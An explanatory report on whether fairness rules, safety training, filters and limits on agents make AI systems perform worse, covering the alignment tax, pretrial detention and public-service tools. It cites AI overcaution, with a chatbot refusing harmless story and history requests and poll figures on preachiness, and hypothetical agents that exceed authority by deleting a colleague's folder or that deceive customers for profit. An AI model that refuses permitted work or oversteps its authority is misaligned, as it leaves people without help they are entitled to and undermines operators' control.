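# Do ethically constrained AI systems perform worse than unconstrained ones, and what should "worse" mean?

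## What is being compared when an ethically constrained AI system is called worse?

An ethical constraint is a limit on an AI system's data, training, outputs or actions, imposed for a moral reason such as fairness, safety, honesty, privacy or consent. Developers, customers, regulators and courts all impose such limits. Many people believe that a system that must also be fair, harmless or honest will do its job less well than one that only has to do the job.

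Johnson County, Kansas, offers mental health outreach to people at risk of going to jail, and can approach 500 of them in a four-month period. Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020), in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, describe a tool they developed with the county to choose the 500. A statistical model scores each person's risk of entering jail within the next year, and the unconstrained tool takes the 500 highest scores. These lists included a larger share of the white people who were heading for jail than of the non-white people who were. So the researchers also tried the tool with a fairness rule. They gave each group its own cut-off score, chosen so that the list would still have 500 names but would include the same share of the people heading for jail in both groups.

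The claim is that the rule makes the tool worse. If the scores are any good, the top 500 should contain more people who will really enter jail than any other 500, and swapping some of them for people with lower scores should lose some correct names. An invented case shows what such a loss would look like. Take 10,000 people, of whom 1,200 will enter jail within the year, 700 of them white and 500 non-white. (The 12% rate matches the county's data; the other numbers are made up.)

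| | Without the rule | With the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Names on the list | 500 | 500 |
| People on the list who enter jail | 250 | 240 |
| White people in need whom the list reaches | 175 of 700 (25%) | 140 of 700 (20%) |
| Non-white people in need whom the list reaches | 75 of 500 (15%) | 100 of 500 (20%) |

Here the rule reduces the number of correct names by ten. But it also gives people in need the same chance of help whatever their group, which the list made without the rule did not. The second tool is worse if correct names are the only measure.

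### Where a constraint can act

The Kansas rule changes only what happens to the model's scores, not the model itself. Other constraints apply earlier, to the training data, which is the text, images or records a system learns from. A hospital might leave out the records of patients who never agreed to their use. A developer can also add data. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), for example, describes mixing synthetic data into a model's ordinary training data to make good behaviour more likely from the start.

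A constraint can also be part of the training objective, the quantity that training raises or lowers. A lender can train a credit model to make few errors and, in the same calculation, penalise it for making more errors about women than about men. Developers usually constrain language models, the systems behind chatbots, with a further round of training after the main one, in which examples or ratings of its answers teach the model to refuse dangerous requests. Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Who Pays More for Safety?*, count only this later round as "safety alignment" and exclude the filtering of harmful data. A loss of performance measured by their definition therefore doesn't include any effect of that filtering.

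Filters work outside the model, on the requests that go in and the answers that come out. In June 2026, the AI company Anthropic put filters around its model Claude Fable 5. When a user asks about certain topics, a less capable model answers instead (Anthropic, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). Small AI systems called classifiers flag risky requests according to a written set of rules, and a flagged request triggers a "fallback" to the weaker model (Constantin, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, 2026).

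The last place is the action itself. An AI agent carries out tasks on its own, using tools such as email, a web browser or a company's payment system. Its operator can forbid it to spend more than a set amount, lie to a supplier or touch files outside one folder. *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (2026) tests whether an agent did the task, stayed within its authority and rejected outsiders' attempts to control it. An agent that frees up disk space by deleting a colleague's folder has done the task but exceeded its authority.

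One product can carry constraints of all four kinds, and then a drop in its score does not reveal which of them is responsible.

### The numbers used to score a system

Accuracy, in the strict sense, is the share of all predictions that turn out right, and it can be badly misleading. In the invented county, the tool without the fairness rule correctly lists 250 people and correctly leaves off 8,550 who stay out of jail. That makes 8,800 correct predictions out of 10,000, or 88%. A tool that listed nobody would have the same accuracy but help no one.

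Precision is the share of people on the list who belong there, which is 50% (250 out of 500) without the rule and 48% with it. Recall is the share of all the people in need whom the list includes, about 21% without the rule and 20% with it. Rodolfa and colleagues use precision to judge how good a list is, and compare recall between groups to judge how fair it is. They point out that when the list has a fixed length, accuracy, precision and recall all rank the tools the same way, because all three depend on the number of correct names. They also say that they use "accuracy" in its everyday sense, for whichever measure of correctness suits the programme. In this sense, much of the argument about a "fairness-accuracy trade-off", in which treating groups equally is said to reduce predictive accuracy, is about precision.

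Language models are commonly compared by benchmark pass rate, the share of a fixed set of problems that a model solves, for example by writing a program that passes its tests or giving the right answer to a sum. In *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) recorded the test version and testing conditions beside each score where they could. Where those details were missing, they kept only a narrower claim in words. They warn that once the best models have similar scores on a benchmark, the wording of the prompts, or test questions that have leaked into the training data, can matter as much as the gap between two scores. They also cite a review of 445 articles on benchmarks, of which only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. These problems make it hard to measure how much a constraint lowers a model's score, because the difference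 may well be small.

A refusal rate is the share of requests that a model declines. A high rate is good when the requests are dangerous and bad when they are harmless. Researchers call it over-refusal when a model declines a harmless request because it mistook it for a harmful one. Measuring the rate takes repeated tries, because a model can respond differently to the same prompts. In *I used to love Claude*, Grush (2026) describes asking for help with a short story in which aliens deliver lost texts that cast doubt on religious claims. Claude refused outright, but it complied without comment when given the same prompts in a new conversation.

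Counting refusals misses answers that comply but hold something back. To catch those, Yoon and colleagues have another AI model pick the more helpful of two answers, one from a safety-trained model and one from its unconstrained counterpart, and count how often the unconstrained model wins. Ties aside, two equally helpful models would each win half the time, so the baseline is one half, not zero. The problem is more serious for agents. *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* objects that a score based only on whether the system refused or complied cannot measure restraint, so an agent that complies within its authority gets the same score as one that exceeds its authority to comply.

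Researchers often score agents by money or points, such as the balance of a simulated shop at the end of a year or the final score in a game. These totals are easy to compare, but they don't show how the agent reached them, so money gained by cheating a customer counts in full.

### Baseline, metric and tasks

*Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) writes the capability that a language model loses through safety training, its "alignment tax", as a subtraction:

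$$\Delta_{\text{tax}} = \Phi(\theta_{\text{pre}}; D_{\text{eval}}) - \Phi(\theta_{\text{safe}}; D_{\text{eval}})$$

Here θ<sub>pre</sub> is the model before safety training, θ<sub>safe</sub> is the model after it, Φ is the metric, and D<sub>eval</sub> is the set of test tasks. The same subtraction applies to a fairness rule, a filter or a limit on an agent. It requires every term, so anyone who says a constrained system is worse has to specify the system it is compared with (the baseline), the metric and the test tasks.

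The baseline should ideally be the same system without the constraint. If a safety-trained model gives poorer answers in Korean than in English, the safety training may have caused the gap, or the model's Korean may have been weak all along. Testing only that model cannot show which. Yoon and colleagues address this problem by comparing the model with a copy whose internal weights they edited to remove its tendency to refuse. The edit might harm some languages more than others, so they check for that separately, and they also repeat the safety training from scratch on matched copies.

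Other baselines are cruder. A language model fresh from its main training has not yet learned to follow instructions reliably, so it differs from a finished chatbot in much besides safety. A "helpful-only" model, trained to follow instructions but not to refuse harmful ones, is a better baseline. Grush found older Claude models easier to work with than newer ones and suspected that tighter safeguards were the reason, but those models also differ in many other ways.

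Filters allow a cleaner comparison, since a company can switch them off without retraining the model. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the two products are the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards in biology and cybersecurity and is open to everyone, while organisations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply for Mythos. But Mythos is constrained too. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the preceding versions describes its safeguards as "more permissive", and both products share any constraints introduced in training.

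The strictness of the constraint also matters. Two models may both have had safety training, but if one still answers half of all dangerous requests and the other almost none, there is no reason to expect the same loss from both. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) therefore defines the tax as the capability a stated model loses when it is brought to a stated safety target. It measures that loss either on a fixed set of tests or as an equivalent amount of training compute.

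Researchers use the word "tax" for different measures. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) uses "safety tax" as a synonym for "alignment tax" to mean a loss of general performance, including problem solving, coding and conversation. Yoon and colleagues use "safety tax" only for a loss of reasoning ability and call their own, broader measure "safety cost". In *Alignment Pretraining*, the tax includes both any lost capability and the difficulty of adding a method to a developer's training process. Researchers who define the tax differently could disagree about its size even if they agree on every measurement.

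The choice of tasks alone can determine whether a constrained system looks worse. Constantin reports that when Fable 5 came out, its filters blocked almost all biology questions. Such filters would greatly lower a system's score on a biology quiz but barely change its score on a coding benchmark. Yoon and colleagues criticize a lot of earlier work for the same reason, because it tested safety on dangerous prompts and usefulness on ordinary ones that rarely set off the safeguards. They instead use harmless questions that sound dangerous, so that the safeguards come into play but a helpful answer is still the right one. These questions suit their purpose, but they are a poor guide to how much a constraint reduces usefulness in an average day's use, because most people seldom ask such things.

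### Who makes the claim, and who denies it

*Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues, 2017) claims that "fairness has a cost". It compares rules for deciding which defendants to hold in jail before trial, using data from Broward County, Florida. The metric is the violent crime a rule prevents minus the cost of the detentions it orders. The baseline is the rule that does best on that metric with no fairness condition, and this rule applies the same cut-off score to every defendant. The constrained rules must satisfy a formal fairness condition, such as detaining equal shares of each racial group, or equal shares of the people in each group who would not have gone on to commit a violent crime. The paper adds that a single cut-off for everyone is itself one understanding of equality, so even the "unconstrained" rule satisfies a moral principle.

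*Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent* (2026) describes how posing the problem this way, as maximising accuracy subject to a fairness condition, led much of the field to presume a trade-off, and cites newer work that finds none in some settings. Rodolfa and colleagues call the trade-offs negligible in the public programmes they studied. In *Machine Learning Can Be Fair and Accurate*, Aupperlee (2021) quotes Ghani as saying, "You actually can get both." Ghani adds that developers have to design for fairness deliberately and that off-the-shelf systems will not do it.

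For language models, the corresponding claim is called the alignment tax, and some researchers define the term in a way that assumes the claim is true. The 2025 survey defines the safety tax as a loss that safety training "will inevitably" cause, which leaves no name for cases where someone looks for the loss and finds none.

Users complain about refusals rather than scores. Constantin quotes one who joked that Fable 5 "still refuses to answer how babies are made". Grush reports similar trouble with a question about Zoroaster's influence on Judaism. Of the 168 readers who voted in a poll with Grush's article, 36% found Claude too preachy, while 39% had noticed no problem.

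Some officials object to the limits themselves. In a memorandum of January 9, 2026, the US Department of War (2026) called for models "free from usage policy constraints" that may limit lawful military uses, and required "any lawful use" wording in its AI contracts within 180 days. Lopez, in *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, reports a speech in which Secretary Pete Hegseth ruled out AI models "that won't allow you to fight wars". The memorandum cites no test on which a constrained model scored lower. The department objects to limits on what a model may be used for, and by that standard a model that refuses a lawful military task fails even if it could have done the task well.

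## When must a constraint lower the score, and by how much?

The general argument for expecting a loss fits on one line. Let S be the set of options open to a system, T the smaller set that remains once a constraint has ruled some out, and f the score. Then

$$\max_{x \in T} f(x) \le \max_{x \in S} f(x)$$

because the best option in T is also a member of S. The difference between the two sides is the price of the constraint. *The Implementation Cost of Fairness in Service Policy Selection* (2026) defines the "price of fairness" in this way, as the highest value among all of an organisation's possible policies minus the highest value among the fair ones. The price may be zero, but it cannot be negative. Nothing here depends on the constraint being a moral one. A ban on models that use shoe size would obey the same inequality.

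The proof assumes that both sides use the same metric, that options are chosen and judged on the same data, and that the search finds the best option in each set. In practice, any of these assumptions can be false.

### Where the proof stops applying

Comparisons often change the metric without emphasizing the change. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) covers eight evaluations of fairness rules that adjust a model's decisions after training. It reports how much the rules reduce accuracy, but warns that these losses also include the effect of changing the objective of the decisions, so the fairness rules may not account for the whole loss. A metric can also be wrong for both the constrained and unconstrained systems, for instance if it counts arrests when the aim is to predict crimes.

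The second assumption almost always fails when people use a model, because developers choose it using past records and then apply it to new people. A lender might test 201 candidate rules on 100 past loans. Of these rules, 200 use customers' location records. Each of the 200 has a true accuracy of 70%, and their mistakes are unrelated, but by luck the best of them will typically get about 82 of the 100 past loans right. The last rule ignores location and has a true accuracy of 72%. If a privacy constraint forbids location records, the lender has to use the last rule, which looks about ten points worse on the past loans but is two points more accurate on new ones.

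The unconstrained lender has overfitted, meaning that it chose a rule for its fit to accidents of the data at hand. *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas, 2024) points out that machine-learning procedures are designed to give up some performance on existing data to do better on new data, typically by considering only simple models. This restriction is also a constraint, and developers adopt it to raise the score on new data, which is the score that matters.

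According to *A Convex Framework for Fair Regression* (2017), a penalty on complexity is always meant to improve prediction, whereas fairness is a goal in itself. A fairness rule may happen to reduce overfitting, but only as a side effect. Overfitting can also make a fairness rule ineffective. A large neural network may make almost no errors on its training data for any group, which leaves a penalty on unequal errors with almost nothing to correct. *Technical Challenges for Training Fair Neural Networks* (2021) found that networks trained with such penalties could be less fair on new data than networks trained without them.

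Nobody can try every setting of a large network, so training ends with a model that is good but probably not the best. A constraint may happen to lead training to a better one. In one of the eight evaluations, a constrained model was slightly more accurate than its own baseline. This doesn't contradict the inequality, because the unconstrained model could have made the same decisions, but its training didn't find them.

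*The Implementation Cost of Fairness in Service Policy Selection* separates the price of fairness from its "implementation cost", the amount of testing an organisation needs to be confident it has picked the best fair policy. A rule can require extra testing even when its price of fairness is zero.

### Binding constraints and the price of a place

A hypothetical support programme has 100 places and serves two groups of 100 people each. In group A, 60 people each have a 0.8 chance of needing help and 40 each have a 0.3 chance. In group B, 30 people each have a 0.8 chance and 70 each have a 0.5 chance. The programme wants to reach as many people in need as it can, so it gives places first to those most likely to need help. An alternative rule, for comparison, gives each group 50 places.

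| | Best choice | 50 places for each group |
|---|---|---|
| From A, chance 0.8 | 60 | 50 |
| From A, chance 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| From B, chance 0.8 | 30 | 30 |
| From B, chance 0.5 | 10 | 20 |
| Expected number in need | 77 | 74 |

The rule moves ten places from A to B, so three fewer people in need get a place, or 0.3 per place moved. This is the difference in probability of need between the person who loses the place (0.8) and the person who gains it (0.5).

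A rule reserving at least 35 places for group B would have cost nothing, since the best choice already gives B 40. Such a constraint is not binding: it rules out some options, but not the one that scores best. The constraint starts to bind at the 41st place. If k is the number of places reserved for B, the best achievable result is

$$V(k) = \begin{cases} 77 & \text{if } k \le 40 \\ 77 - 0.3\,(k-40) & \text{if } 40 < k \le 100 \end{cases}$$

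The 0.3 is the constraint's Lagrange multiplier, the rate at which the best score falls as the constraint tightens. It is also the bonus that would lead a programme with no quota to accept the same result. If everyone in group B had 0.3 added to their score, B's people with a 0.5 chance would tie with A's people with a 0.8 chance, and splitting the places equally would be as good as any other choice.

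The loss per place can change as the programme reserves more places. If it had to reserve places for group A instead, the first 60 would not lower the score. Each of the next ten would lower it by 0.2, because people with a 0.3 chance of being in need would replace people with a 0.5 chance. After that, each place would lower it by 0.5, because the people replaced would have a 0.8 chance. Reserving 80 places for A would therefore mean reaching seven fewer people in need.

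The loss also depends on the definition of fairness. On average, 60 people in group A and 59 in group B need help. With 50 places for each group, the programme reaches 67% of those in need in A but only 58% in B. The Kansas tool was designed to reach the same share of those in need in each group. Here that would take about 46 places for A and 54 for B, and the loss would rise from 3 people to 4.2.

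### Why small departures can be cheap

In the 100-places example the first place moved costs as much as the tenth. In many other problems the first steps away from the best choice cost almost nothing. Suppose that a system's accuracy depends on a cut-off t according to

$$\text{accuracy} = 0.80 - 0.5\,(t-0.5)^2$$

The best cut-off is 0.50, where accuracy is 80%. Moving it from 0.50 to 0.55 lowers accuracy by 0.125 percentage points, and moving it from 0.50 to 0.70 lowers accuracy by 2 points. The second move is four times as long but lowers accuracy sixteen times as much, because the slope is zero at the top of a smooth curve and the loss grows with the square of the distance from the top.

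In selection problems where many people score close to the cut-off, a small shift in the cut-off lowers the total score very little. If a programme shifts its cut-off by a small amount d, only people within d of the old cut-off get a different decision. Their number is roughly proportional to d, and each changed decision lowers the total score by at most d, so the total loss is roughly proportional to d². In the 100-places example, nobody scores between 0.5 and 0.8, so even the first swap causes a sizeable loss.

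*Optimal Learning in Fairness-Aware Contextual Bandits* (2026) proves a result of this kind for systems that learn by trial and error which of two options suits each person. Its fairness rule limits how sharply the chance of getting an option may change between people with similar features, and a number L sets how loose that limit is. At L = 0 everyone must have the same chance, and the loss is at its largest. Once the limit is loose enough, the loss shrinks in proportion to 1/L², so doubling L cuts it to about a quarter. As before, this is because the limit forces a gradual switch from one option to the other, which alters decisions mainly for people near the boundary, for whom the two options are about equally good.

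The argument applies only to small departures. The same paper finds that the loss stays close to its maximum when L is small. The argument also fails when the best option lies at the edge of what is possible. If a sales agent earns more with every misleading message it sends, its best unconstrained policy is to send as many as it can. Its earnings don't level off near that limit, so giving up the first message may cost as much as giving up any other.

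### What governs the size of the loss

Menon and Williamson (2018), in *The cost of fairness in binary classification*, ask what accuracy one can expect at best for a given level of fairness. A preprint from the year before, *The cost of fairness in classification* (2017), sets out the derivation. They consider a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to hire a candidate. Let η(x) be the probability that a candidate with features x would do well, and let c be the probability above which hiring is worthwhile. Without a fairness rule, the best policy is to hire whenever η(x) is greater than c. Now let η̄(x) be the probability that the candidate belongs to a particular group, and c̄ a fixed reference level for it. If the rule asks for similar hiring rates across groups, the best policy is to hire whenever

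$$\eta(x) - c - \lambda\,(\bar{\eta}(x) - \bar{c}) > 0$$

λ plays the same role as the 0.3 bonus in the example above. When λ is positive, candidates who probably belong to the favoured group need a higher chance of doing well to get in, and the others can get in with a lower one. When the system knows each person's group, the formula reduces to a separate cut-off for each group.

From this policy they derive the loss. If τ is the level of fairness required, and the policy leaves no decision to chance, the loss is

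$$F(\tau) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,|\eta(X) - c| \cdot \mathbf{1}\{\text{the decision about } X \text{ changes}\}\,\big]$$

Each changed decision lowers the score by the distance between that person's probability and the cut-off, and unchanged decisions have no effect. In the 100-places example, the marginal person has a 0.5 chance, so c is 0.5. The ten people who lose their places are each 0.3 above the cut-off and the ten who gain them are exactly on it, so the total loss is again 3.

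Menon and Williamson show that the loss is zero up to some level of fairness, namely whatever the best unconstrained policy already achieves. This free range is wide when the people likely to do well are not mainly the people likely to belong to one group. It is also wide when the features say little about group membership. Beyond that range, each further unit of fairness costs at least as much as the one before, provided fairness is a difference in rates between groups. (The proof does not cover ratios, such as the American "80% rule" for comparing selection rates.)

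Two simple cases show what shapes the curve. In both, candidates are spread evenly along a line from −1 to 1, and those above some point t belong to the group. In the first case, every candidate above 0 will certainly do well and every candidate below 0 certainly won't. Once a trade-off begins, the loss rises in a straight line, because every changed decision is a definite mistake. In the second case, the chance of doing well rises gradually along the line. The loss then follows a curve, because changing the decision about a borderline candidate adds little loss. In both cases, moving t away from 0 makes group and outcome less alike and widens the range over which the constraint causes no loss.

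At the other extreme, the loss can be nearly total. *Price of Fairness in Short-Term and Long-Term Algorithmic Selections* (2026) measures the price as the fraction of the best achievable result lost to a fairness rule. It constructs a case with two groups whose distributions do not overlap, where that fraction can come arbitrarily close to 1. This is a worst case and gives no reason to expect losses of that size in an ordinary programme.

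Menon and Williamson stress that the trade-off they measure is a property of the problem, not of the technique. But they assume exact knowledge of the probabilities and leave the effect of limited data to later work. With real models, the technique matters a great deal. In FairGround, one of the post-processing evaluations, three models each cut the gap in selection rates between groups by 96 to 97%, but their accuracy fell by 15.9, 14.8 and 1.0 percentage points. If a loss of 1.0 points was achievable, the problem itself cannot have required the two larger losses.

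### Many models with the same accuracy

*Model Multiplicity* (Black, Raghavan and Barocas, 2022) collects evidence that there are usually many best unconstrained models, rather than the single one assumed so far. "Model multiplicity" means that models with equivalent accuracy differ in how they work or in what they predict. Accuracies are equivalent when the difference between them has no practical importance, as with 97.8989% and 97.8990%. Such models can come from different input features, samples of training data or random numbers at the start of training. If at least one of them satisfies a fairness rule, the rule is not binding and imposing it lowers accuracy by practically nothing.

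Unless developers look for a fair model among the equally accurate ones, they have no reason to expect to get one. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) notes that a model picked at random from a set with nearly equal accuracy may be much more discriminatory than the least discriminatory model in the set. In *The Cost of Arbitrariness for Individuals* (2024), small neural networks with similar performance varied in robustness and privacy as well as in their predictions.

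Multiplicity doesn't always help meet a particular constraint. The 100-places example has many equally good best choices, because the last ten places can go to any ten of the 70 people in group B with a 0.5 chance of being in need. Each version reaches 77 people in need, so the programme could pick one that favours, say, parents of young children. But every version gives A 60 places and B 40, so none meets a rule that requires 50 each.

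Black and colleagues prove that as models approach the best predictor the data allow, their predictions must converge, except for people whose outcomes are no more predictable than a coin flip. This leaves less room to choose between models, but the researchers think current models are far enough from that limit to leave plenty. More flexible models can even disagree with one another more than simple ones do, because small accidents of training affect them more.

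Laufer and colleagues calculate when a model must trade performance for fairness, defined as selecting an equal share of each group. If the groups differ in the share of members who qualify, a perfectly accurate model must select unequal shares. But below a certain level of performance, there is always another way of selecting people that performs at least as well and selects equal shares. Suppose two groups are the same size, and 60% of people in one and 40% in the other would repay a loan. If the lender weighs both kinds of error equally, the threshold under their formula is 90% accuracy. A lender whose model is 85% accurate therefore cannot claim that the trade-off is mathematically unavoidable.

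This result is weaker than it may seem, as Laufer and colleagues acknowledge, because it counts ways of selecting people that no reasonable model could find. In the 100-places example, someone who knew exactly who needed help could fill all 100 places with people in need, 50 from each group. A programme that has only the probabilities cannot do this, so with an equal split it reaches three fewer people in need.

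*No-Free-Fairness* (2026) considers other definitions of fairness, which require a system to perform equally well for each group. A perfect predictor would meet this requirement automatically, so the conflict with accuracy comes from errors that no model can remove. *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent* adds that a loss of accuracy is inevitable in theory if the most accurate model makes more errors for one group and nobody can improve its predictions for that group. Equality then requires worse predictions for the others. Researchers have sometimes avoided this loss by collecting more data, which improved both accuracy and fairness. This does not contradict the one-line proof, because new data add options that were not in the original set.

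Finding a fair model among the accurate ones is a separate problem. Laufer and colleagues prove that finding the least discriminatory option at a given level of performance is NP-hard, so no known method does it quickly in every case. They also show that a developer with full information can efficiently get very close to it. They tested a much cruder search on real data, training models on the Adult dataset to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year. They retrained each type of model on random resamples, picked the candidate with the smallest gap in selection rates out of up to 100, and checked it on data not used in the choice.

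With random forests, which combine many decision trees, the gap shrank by about 0.010 and the performance score rose by about 0.012. With logistic regression, a simpler method, the gap shrank by 0.017 but performance fell by 0.019. On a much smaller German credit dataset, the search produced no statistically significant reduction in the gap. Each comparison was with the average candidate, so a developer who would otherwise pick the most accurate candidate might lose more performance.

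Multiplicity also raises a problem for individuals. If two models are equally accurate and only one would grant a particular applicant a loan, accuracy cannot explain why the lender used the other. Black and colleagues suggest that developers write down in advance their requirements besides accuracy, then settle the remaining differences by a deliberate method, such as a majority vote among the acceptable models or an open random draw. They also cite an argument by the legal scholar Pauline Kim that affects the choice of baseline. Kim argues that nobody is entitled to have a lender use one model rather than an equally accurate one, so an applicant who does worse under the fairer model has not lost anything they were entitled to.

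Black, Kim and colleagues (2024) propose in *Less Discriminatory Algorithms* that the law should require a company defending a model with discriminatory effects to show that it made a reasonable effort to find a less discriminatory one before using it. Laufer and colleagues warn against punishing companies for every fairer model they considered and rejected. When they ran their search on random forests with resampled data, the model it selected had the smallest gap on new data only 37% of the time, so a company searching in good faith would usually have rejected a model that later proved fairer.

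## How much accuracy do fairness rules cost in bail, public services, lending and medicine?

In theory, a fairness rule can remove anywhere from none to nearly all of a system's benefit, so only measurement can show how much is lost in a given field. Corbett-Davies and colleagues estimated a large loss in decisions about jail before trial, while Rodolfa and colleagues found almost none in four public programmes. Both teams used real records and made their tools fair in much the same way, by giving each group its own cut-off score.

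### Jail before trial in Broward County

Judges across the United States use risk scores when they decide whether to release a defendant before trial. In Broward County, Florida, the scores came from a tool called COMPAS, which rates people from 1 to 10 using more than 100 facts about them. The news organisation ProPublica had compiled the county's records. Corbett-Davies and colleagues took from them 3,377 black and white defendants with two years of follow-up, and checked whether the police had arrested each one for a violent crime in that time. (Whether arrests are the right thing to predict is a separate question.)

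They built their own risk model from these records, leaving out race. Its AUC (area under the curve) was 0.75, against 0.73 for COMPAS. AUC is the chance that a model scores a random person who went on to offend higher than a random person who did not, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

Every version of the tool detained 30% of defendants, the share that COMPAS rated as medium or high risk. With no fairness rule, it detained the 30% with the highest scores, which included 40% of black defendants and 18% of white defendants. Among people who did not go on to commit a violent crime, it would have detained 32% of black defendants and 14% of white defendants.

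The researchers then imposed three fairness rules, one at a time. Statistical parity requires the tool to detain the same share of each group. Predictive equality requires it to detain the same share of the people in each group who would not have committed a violent crime. Conditional statistical parity requires it to detain the same share of each group only among defendants with a similar number of prior convictions (none, one or two, three or four, five or more). For each rule, the researchers found the cut-offs that prevented the most violent crime while detaining 30% of defendants.

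| Fairness rule | Share of detainees who are low risk | Estimated rise in violent crime by released defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | 17% | 9% |
| Predictive equality | 14% | 7% |
| Conditional statistical parity | 10% | 4% |

"Low risk" here means anyone the tool would have released if it had considered only public safety. Detaining 30% of the 3,377 defendants means jailing about 1,013 people. Under statistical parity, roughly 172 of them would be low-risk people who would otherwise have gone home, and about the same number of higher-risk people would be free instead.

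These are estimates from old records, averaged over 100 random splits of the data into a part for training and a part for testing, and the results table gives no margins of error. They also depend on the researchers' choices, such as which facts count as legitimate reasons to detain someone. If the law treated every fact in the file as a legitimate reason, the third rule would rule nothing out and would make no difference to the results. The metric also counts only the immediate effects of a decision, as Corbett-Davies and colleagues point out, so it leaves out effects such as a change in how much people trust the courts.

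### Four public programmes

Rodolfa and colleagues studied programmes that offer help or protection but can't reach everyone, such as the mental health outreach in Johnson County, Kansas. They had built tools for the first three programmes below with the agencies that ran them. The fourth is hypothetical and based on public data from DonorsChoose, a site where teachers ask for donations. They included it so that others could repeat the analysis.

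| Programme | Length of the list | Overall rate of the predicted outcome | Groups compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health outreach, Kansas | 500 people | 12% enter jail | White and non-white people |
| Housing inspections, San Jose, California | 500 properties | 43% have a violation | Higher- and lower-income neighbourhoods |
| Dropout prevention, El Salvador | 10,000 students | 25% leave school | Students well over the usual age for their grade, and others |
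| Help with school fundraising, United States | 1,000 projects | 24% miss their target | Poorer schools and others |

They judged each list by its precision and called it fair if recall was equal across groups. To equalise recall, they first ranked the members of each group by score. For each person, they calculated the share of that group's people in need that the list would reach if it went down to that person. They then merged the groups in order of this share and stopped when the list was full, which set the number of places for each group.

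They set these cut-offs using one period's records and tested them on a later period, because a county has to choose its cut-offs before it knows who will enter jail. They repeated the test over five to ten periods in each programme.

In the original lists, recall was about 50% higher for white people than for non-white people in Kansas, and the disparity between the two groups of students in El Salvador reached 250%. The separate cut-offs greatly reduced these gaps, and precision changed by no more than one percentage point in any of the four programmes. None of the changes in precision was statistically significant, but with so few test periods, a real loss could easily go undetected. The small size of the changes is a better reason to believe the result. Still, one percentage point is five people on the Kansas list and 100 students on the Salvadoran one, and a ministry might not consider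 100 students negligible.

The researchers also tried choosing the best model for each group separately and combining them. This more elaborate method did not improve precision, and it was worse at equalising recall for Hispanic people, who made up about 11% of the Kansas population studied. With so few Hispanic people to test on, a model could look better than it was, and the method then gave the group too few places.

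### Why the two results differ

Part of the difference comes from the unit of loss. Corbett-Davies and colleagues report the rise in crime as a percentage of the crime committed by released defendants, while Rodolfa and colleagues report the change in precision in percentage points. In an invented example, a court detains 300 of 1,000 defendants, and 170 of the 1,000 would commit a violent crime if released. Without a fairness rule, the court detains 100 of those 170 and releases the other 70. If a rule raises violent crime by 9%, the court releases about 76 of them and detains about 94, so precision falls from 33% to 31%. A 4% rise, the figure for the mildest rule, would lower precision by a little under one point, which might count as negligible by the standard used for the public programmes.

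A loss of precision can also be converted into an increase in unprevented harm. In the invented Kansas county at the start of this report, 1,200 people needed help and 250 of them got one of the 500 places, leaving 950 without help. A one-point fall in precision would mean five fewer people reached, which increases the number left out by about 0.5%. So the worst loss in Broward County is about twice a one-point loss in Kansas when both are measured in points of precision, and about 17 times as large when both are measured as percentage increases in unprevented harm. Precision suits a manager who wants to use 500 places well, but the increase in unprevented harm is closer to what matters to potential victims of violent crime.

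The studies also used different fairness rules. In the Broward study, the estimate ranged from 4% to 9% depending on the rule, with the same defendants and risk scores. Rodolfa and colleagues imposed equal recall, which is not one of the three Broward rules, and did not test statistical parity. Because both the rule and the setting differed, the results cannot show how much of the gap between the studies comes from each.

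A third possible reason is that the groups in Broward County had very different risk scores. More of the black defendants had high scores, partly because more of them had prior arrests. But a conflict can arise even when two groups have the same average risk. Both would average 20% if everyone in the first group had a 20% risk, while half of the second had a 5% risk and half had a 35% risk. A cut-off of 30% would then detain nobody in the first group and half of the second. Corbett-Davies and colleagues make the same point with simulated groups. The conflict depends on how many people in each group are above the cut-off, and how far above.

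For the public programmes, the paper's table of settings gives only overall rates of need, so it doesn't show how much those rates differed between groups. But the lists began with disparities of 50% to 250%, so the small loss of accuracy can't be due to their having been nearly fair already.

Rodolfa and colleagues suggest list length as another explanation. The Salvadoran list has places for about 3% of 300,000 students, so even the students near the cut-off are at high risk. Moving the cut-off slightly therefore changes recall a lot, and small departures from the best choice sacrifice little accuracy. A tool that selects a large share of people has to move its cut-offs further for the same change in recall. Broward County, with 30% detained, fits this account. However, when the researchers varied the length of the Kansas list, precision was essentially the same with and without the fairness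 rule at every length they tried, so the explanation remains a guess. They also expect fairness rules to reduce accuracy more where the data predict outcomes much less well for one group than for another.

### Newer tests on more datasets

The accuracy cost may not be negligible across all datasets and methods. *FAIRPLAI* (2025) compared ordinary models with fairness-constrained ones on five datasets, using rules that equalise either selection rates or error rates. Accuracy differed by at most six percentage points. The unconstrained models were slightly more accurate on three datasets (income, student performance and COMPAS) and equally accurate on the other two (AIDS and diabetes). The paper describes accuracy as stable, but six points would be a serious loss for most lenders. It is also six times the largest change that Rodolfa and colleagues saw, although they measured precision.

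*FairContrast* (2025) reports fairness "without compromising performance" for its own new method on three datasets, but developers have a strong incentive to tune their own methods well. In the FairGround evaluation described in the last section, similar gains in fairness reduced accuracy by anywhere from 1 to about 16 points. That range is a better guide to what an ordinary user might get.

Researchers have also examined fewer situations than the number of papers suggests. *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning* (2026) reviewed methods that try to treat both groups and individuals fairly, and found that most of the tests used the same three datasets: Adult, COMPAS and German Credit. The COMPAS data are the same Broward County records discussed earlier. Good results on all three datasets provide little evidence of how well a method would work in hospitals or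 schools.

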